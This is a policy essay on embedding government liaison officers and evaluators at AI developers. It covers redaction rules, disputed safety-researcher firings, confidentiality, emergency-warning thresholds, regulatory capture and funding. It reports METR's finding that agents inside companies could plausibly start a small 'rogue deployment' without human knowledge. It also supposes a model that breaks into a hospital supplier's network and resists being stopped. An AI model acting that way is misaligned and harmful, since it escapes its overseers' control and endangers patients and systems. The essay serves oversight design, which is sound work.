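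On 14 October, METR proposed reporting principles under which, according to Reuters, developers should allow timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR's November assessment did well on both standards, coming out a week after the work ended and labelling its gaps. Other evaluators have adopted similar rules. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and it indicates whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. According to thezvi, Apollo's November agreement allows OpenAI to ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.

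These rules help only with information that evaluators have seen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but this is a good criticism. METR could list the redacted evidence in a table because its staff had read it, but Apollo can't list material it doesn't know exists. A liaison officer should therefore ask for a written list of what the company has withheld and why, even if each entry is only a few words.

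### The dismissals at OpenAI

How a company treats its staff can also limit what outsiders learn. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's account, in which he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this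 to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

OpenAI rejects these accounts. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company says that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said an internal investigation had confirmed the violations. OpenAI also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

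The public statements don't show who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, and the three researchers can't easily answer an accusation that nobody has put in writing. In a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, they warned that the firings had frightened former colleagues. They have an obvious interest in the dispute, but the warning is plausible whichever side is right, because staff have seen a man whose job was to talk to METR lose that job and say he was fired for doing it.

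A liaison officer will depend on people in Korbak's position. Before the post begins, the company should give each of her contacts a written list of the subjects they may discuss with her and the name of someone to ask when they are unsure. If a contact tells her more than is allowed but does so in good faith, the company should raise it with her institute before disciplining anyone.

Such employees have only partial legal protection. Since 2016, American law has protected people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A British officer is not such an official, and a reckless training method may not break any law. This protection also doesn't by itself prevent the company from firing someone.

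### Keeping what the officer learns

Developers are right to worry about leaks, and they will soon stop sharing secrets with an officer who can't keep them. METR assigns information to six levels of confidentiality. The lowest is public, and the highest is restricted to people on a particular project. Documents and Slack channels are labelled with their level, so nobody has to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only researchers working on its evaluation can see its answers. These researchers avoid naming the developer even in conversation.

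New METR staff practise answering awkward questions, because people often reveal secrets by accident. A meeting title on a room-booking screen can give one away. So can an honest denial, since if someone says "no, we don't have that model" in March and refuses to comment in June, the refusal suggests that they now have it. An officer should therefore give the same non-answer every time, even when there is nothing to hide. METR also warns its staff about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. If the officer's host company is publicly traded, she should avoid its shares too.

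METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and in August it publicly disclosed its two security incidents. A sending body should hold itself to the same standard and tell the host within a day if its officer loses a laptop or attackers get into its own network. Otherwise it would be in a weak position to complain when a developer waits a month to report a breach.

Under strict separation, one team at the institute could know that a training method made company A's model break through access controls, and another team could see the same behaviour at company B, without either realising that the problem is spreading. At least one senior person should therefore be allowed to read both companies' files. Each company has to agree to this beforehand, because the information is still subject to originator control.

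### Urgent warnings

An ordinary report can take a few weeks, but some findings can't wait even a few days. For these, the sending body and the host should agree in advance on a threshold for raising the alarm, a named recipient with power to act, and a time limit. The host should also consent in advance to sharing any warning that meets the threshold, so that nobody has to reach its lawyers outside working hours to get permission.

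The threshold should be an event that the officer can recognise in an evening. "Serious risk" is too vague. A better one would be that a model has entered an outside system without permission and the company can't show within two hours that it has stopped it. Officials can decide how cautious to be by comparing the cost of a false alarm, C, with the loss that a timely warning would prevent, L. If p is the probability that the danger is real, a warning is worth sending when

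pL > C, or p > C/L

If a false alarm costs hospitals £200,000 in disruption and a timely warning would prevent £10 million of damage, officials should want to hear about any threat with more than a 2% chance of being real. They might set the threshold somewhat higher, because people respond more slowly after several false alarms.

Whoever receives a warning needs power over either the model or the systems it could damage. A British minister can't order an American developer to switch off a model, but Britain's cyber agency can tell hospitals which connections to cut. The officer should send the warning to the agency and to a company executive who can stop the model, and each should have a deputy. They might have 30 minutes to acknowledge the warning and four hours to decide how to respond. If nobody decides in time, the agency should send the warning to the hospitals anyway, marked as unconfirmed.

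Suppose that at 9 pm on a Friday, the officer learns that a model has been inside a hospital supplier's network since 5 pm and that engineers have twice failed to stop it. If all three terms are in place, she makes two calls. The agency acknowledges her call by 9.30, and the hospitals disconnect from the supplier by 1 am.

Without a threshold, the company's manager can call it an ordinary bug and ask her to wait for the morning meeting. She may suspect that he is wrong, but she has no agreed standard to cite, and she knows that a false alarm could damage his goodwill toward her. A threshold that takes months to assess is hardly better in an emergency. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and according to thezvi, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought its November findings showed that the company had already crossed it. In a statement, McCandlish promised the company's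 own analysis "in the coming weeks". A wait of weeks may be acceptable for a trend that develops over a year, but it is too long for the hospitals, which need an answer that night.

If the warning has no named recipient, it may reach only people who lack the authority to act. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F (about 12°C), because cold could stiffen the rubber seals. Managers at one NASA centre disputed the advice, and the company withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the disagreement. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. In the hospital case, the officer's warning might reach only her head of section, who agrees with it and emails it to an office that is closed until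 nine on Monday morning.

Without a time limit, the right person can receive the warning and still do too little. The agency's duty official might reasonably want the company to confirm the facts before she alarms 40 hospitals. The company might want to investigate first, as OpenAI did before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Even the 72-hour limit in Anthropic's draft bill could leave the model in the supplier's network all weekend. Under a four-hour limit, the duty official could wait for the company no later than 1 am.

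## Keeping the officer independent of the host and of politics

An officer who has got on well with a company for two years may be slow to raise the alarm on a Friday night. She likes the engineers, they tell her the problem is nearly fixed, and she will have to face them on Monday. Capture, the drift of overseers towards the interests or outlook of those they oversee, seldom involves bribery and happens mostly through small hesitations like this one.

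The company controls the officer's access, so she may fear losing next month's meetings if she writes a harsh report. If the company pays her or her employer, it can threaten to stop. She may want a job there one day, since developers usually pay far more than governments. She may make friends there and find it hard to write that one of them was careless. After a year of hearing the company's arguments, she may come to agree with them and regard a risk as normal. That change is especially hard to detect, because she would sincerely deny that anyone had influenced her.

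### METR's report on four companies

METR openly acknowledged some of these pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR investigated whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

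The public report did not need the companies' approval. METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information.

When companies leave such an exercise unannounced, their industry can look safer than it is. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three leave after seeing their private results, readers learn about eight companies, only one of which has a serious weakness. They will put the share at about 13% when it is 30%. A government that runs a similar exercise should announce at the start which companies have joined, so that everyone can see who left.

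METR also acknowledged that it relies on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It needed a fairly strong reason to contest a redaction, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

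Careful writers drop claims they can't defend, so the omissions may have done little harm. The danger is that an evaluator will demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. An officer can guard against this by listing every claim she cuts and why. A colleague who has never met the company should read the list twice a year. The officer should also be willing to compare companies, which METR is reluctant to do, because her ministry may well need to know which developer has the weakest monitoring.

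METR has disclosed other ties to the industry, according to NPR. AI companies let it use their products without paying for all the computing power, it works in a research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, so it is more likely to be captured through access and friendship than through money.

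### Accenture at Anthropic

Money matters more in Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, or 20 times the American testing center's yearly allocation.

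Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture the previous December, and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, the finding could hurt a product that another part of Accenture is helping clients adopt. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed this potential conflict.

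Anthropic has been more open about the funding. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the company decided to pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that it thinks long-term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". In its October update, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, meaning that they must not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole has annual revenue of around $70 billion and could easily survive losing the contract, but Faculty is much smaller, and its evaluators may worry more about their jobs.

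On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers signed the open letter on embedded evaluators. They wanted evaluators to have no owners or governors from frontier AI companies, no "other significant commercial business with them", and no payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other commercial business. Nothing public suggests that its pay depends on what it finds, and the conditions AFP quotes would allow a company to pay its evaluator a fixed fee. Anthropic's own long-term position on such payment is stricter than the letter's minimum.

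ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Having more clients would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it might then rely more on a reputation among developers for being easy to work with.

A company can also offer to buy its evaluator. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but the prospect of getting rich from a sale to their host might influence the founders of another small firm.

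### Factory audits in Gujarat

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether direct payment changes what AI evaluators report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran one on pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm that they chose and paid. Researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories for two years. They left about half under the usual system and randomly assigned the rest to a new one.

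Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff then revisited a random sample of factories to repeat the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the back-checks put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

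Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the rules made the difference rather than the auditors' character. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show how well any of them would work alone.

Honesty was also easier to enforce in Gujarat for two reasons. A second team could put a probe in the same chimney and get a comparable reading, whereas two experts may honestly disagree about the same AI training log. The regulator could also punish a factory that broke the limit, but a developer that hosts an officer voluntarily could refuse the back-check.

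### Why closeness cuts both ways

According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The evidence from banks gives some support both for placing overseers close to the company and for keeping them further away.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. He interviewed about two dozen people, mostly inside the bank, and reported in 2009 that supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." He also found that staff were afraid to contradict their managers.

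Beim had no comparison group, and people who have just lived through a crisis may remember more deference than there was. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, better isolates the effect of distance. After an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt relative to their capital and became more likely to fail, compared with similar banks in the same area, which suggests that nearby supervisors had been restraining them.

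*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) gives more reason to worry about closeness. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, on a schedule that the banks don't choose. Federal examiners downgraded the same banks nearly twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners probably worry more about the local economy, so they may be more lenient because of whom they work for rather than how often they visit.

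These findings can all be true if closeness helps an overseer notice problems but makes her less willing to report them. If she notices a share s of all problems and reports a share r of those without softening them, her government gets unsoftened reports of a share sr of all problems.

| Overseer (invented numbers) | Notices (s) | Reports fully (r) | Government hears (sr) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 30% | 95% | About 29% |
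| Works at the company | 60% | 70% | 42% |

On these numbers, the officer at the company is more useful despite being more captured. She would have to soften or drop more than half of what she noticed before her government learned less from her than from an analyst at home. The calculation leaves out the danger that people will trust her silence more because she is there, but it still suggests keeping her at the company and finding ways to raise r.

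### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has tried to get the benefits of closeness while limiting the harm. It normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power site. The operator must give the inspectors a free office and the same immediate access as a regular employee. The operator's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on her way.

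The commission generally limits an inspector to seven years at one site. It also forbids inspectors to own shares in the companies it regulates, has rules about relatives who work for the operator, and sends managers to check inspectors' work and objectivity. These precautions are sensible, but no randomized study has compared rotating inspectors with permanent ones, so the benefit of rotation is mostly assumed.

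Inspectors at the site also can't protect against leniency at headquarters, since a company that can't persuade the officer can go to her boss. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin metal lining. Months earlier, the commission had agreed to let the plant run past the date by which its own staff had wanted an inspection. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it had agreed largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown, though its chairman disputed that.

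### Pressure from the officer's own government

The officer's boss may have political reasons to want a different report from the one she writes. On 8 November 2026, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the American testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center.

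Critics worried that officials might change or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that the center would gain prominence, and perhaps money, by moving closer to the president. Both could easily happen. A director with influence among the president's staff can get a reluctant company to answer her questions, but the same staff can ask her to delay a report until after an election.

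The center was in a weak position to resist. Its director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its safety reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The public record does not show that the White House ordered it to stop. But an agency without a permanent leader is easy to pressure, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed unpublished findings.

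Political pressure on the officer could work for or against the company. A government that has quarrelled with a developer might want its officer to find something alarming there. A foreign ministry might want the officer to find nothing alarming while its trade department is trying to persuade the same developer to build a data centre. Independence from the company would not protect the officer from either kind of pressure.

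A sending body can make interference harder to hide. It could publish a summary of each officer's findings within a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and tell the legislature whenever it misses the deadline. It could also log every request from a minister's office to change a report. The officer should have the right to take a serious concern to a named legislative committee, in private if necessary. A fixed term for the head of the institute would also help. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits government for Congress, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove them. Few safety institutes will get such strong protection, but even a five-year term would be longer than many ministers stay in office.

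### Officials or outside evaluators

The trouble at the American center supports Leicht's case for giving the work to third-party evaluators. He argues that they have the expertise, are independent of feuding departments, get on well with developers' staff and keep the state at a distance from private companies. He grants that the National Security Agency can run some evaluations and that the center has talented people, but he thinks outside evaluators can expand faster.

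The most obvious objection is that nobody elected METR. A minister answers to a legislature, and voters can remove the government, while a nonprofit answers mainly to its board and donors. If METR stopped publishing, the public could not vote it out. The objection is sound in principle, but events in 2026 weaken it. The public center went quiet, while METR kept publishing, including material that embarrassed both its hosts and itself.

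Evaluators also lack powers. Leicht accepts that in practice they can do little except what the government asks, and that officials must decide on each further step. He presents this partly as an advantage, since it makes outside evaluators less intrusive than an agency. But it also means an evaluator who finds a dangerous model can only tell someone else about it. A liaison officer has no power over the model either, but the body she works for may have some.

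The most serious problem is that developers choose their own assessors. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams. A company can also decide which questions outsiders study, so an assessor could do excellent, honest work without ever examining the question that would embarrass its host. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

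Leicht agrees that capture is a real risk but expects it to shrink once the government requires evaluation, because evaluators could then be more adversarial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, also wants a legal mandate, and told NPR that companies now "have all the bargaining power". A mandate would probably help, but if the law still let developers pick their evaluators, the result would resemble the old system in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory but mostly unreliable.

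A government official should therefore hold the liaison post and sign the reports, and outside evaluators should do the technical work that her institute can't. The institute, not the company, should choose the evaluators. This keeps most of the expertise and some of the rapport that Leicht values. It also gives the evaluators someone to complain to when a company refuses them access, and gives the public an official to blame.

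The officer will still need to understand AI research, and many of the people who do have worked for a developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear plants and on AI evaluation for the British government, expects experts to have crossed paths in their careers. If the sending body rejects everyone who has worked in the industry, it may end up with an officer whom engineers can easily fool. It could instead appoint someone from the industry, require her to sell her shares, and keep her away from her former employer for, say, three years.

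### Rotation, money, lots and second looks

Rotation is the easiest precaution. It limits how close friendships become, and a successor may notice things the first officer had stopped seeing. But the departing officer takes her knowledge of the company with her, and her successor has to build it again. If that takes six months, it uses up a quarter of a two-year post, or an eighth of a four-year one. Rotation also does little to prevent capture that sets in within three weeks, as Beim's interviewee described, because a newcomer to a deferential office will learn deference from her colleagues.

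A term of about three years with a two-month handover seems a reasonable compromise. The findings on federal and state examiners suggest rotating the employer as well as the person. For example, the British and Japanese institutes could take turns leading the reviews of one developer. If the Japanese team keeps finding problems in areas where the British team found none, someone should investigate the difference.

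An officer who leaves should not be able to take a job at the company immediately. American law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the regulator, from working for a bank they recently examined. A sending body could copy this rule, but it would have to pay former officers for that year to attract good applicants. However, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) followed the careers of American banking regulators and found that more of them left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. This pattern is more consistent with banks hiring people for their knowledge of tough rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

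Pooled funding would remove the most direct financial threat to the officer's independence. Each developer would pay into a common fund under a formula it cannot change, and someone else would decide how to spend the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the industry, but a reactor's owner cannot take its fees to a more lenient regulator.

American savings banks show what can go wrong when a company can choose its overseer. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it oversaw, and a bank could often change regulators by changing its legal form. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, came under the office's supervision this way in 2007. Washington Mutual supplied more than a tenth of the office's revenue, and the office's supervisors identified many problems at the bank but did little to force changes before it collapsed in 2008.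 Congress later abolished the office. An AI fund should therefore cap the share of its money that comes from any one developer, perhaps at a quarter, and let no developer leave because it dislikes a finding.

In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay outside evaluators for their work. The question is simpler for a liaison officer, because a government can pay her from taxes. But a minister can cut that budget, so a levy fixed in law might protect her from her own government as well as from the company.

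Random assignment keeps the host from choosing its overseer, and the result from Gujarat makes it attractive. But it requires a pool of qualified people, and AI has few. If there are only two qualified candidates, and one worked for the company until last year, drawing lots achieves little. A workable version might start with five names. The company could strike out one, giving its reasons in writing, and the institute would draw from the other four. For technical reviews, the institute could keep a list of approved evaluators and draw from it in the same way.

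A sending body should start with second reviews, since they need the fewest people and check the work itself. Suppose another official re-examines a random 20% of the officer's findings each year, using the same records. If the officer has softened ten findings, the review has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one of them. If she has softened only three, the chance is about 49%. She won't know which findings the reviewer will pick, so she has a reason to be careful with all of them.

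The reviewer should come from another team and should not see the officer's conclusion until they have written their own. The reviewer also needs the original records, so the officer's contract has to give the reviewer the same access she has. Some disagreement is healthy, because logs are often ambiguous, but the institute should worry if the officer nearly always takes the more lenient view. If she rates 14 of 16 disputed incidents as less serious than the reviewer does, her manager should talk to her about it and probably bring forward her next posting.
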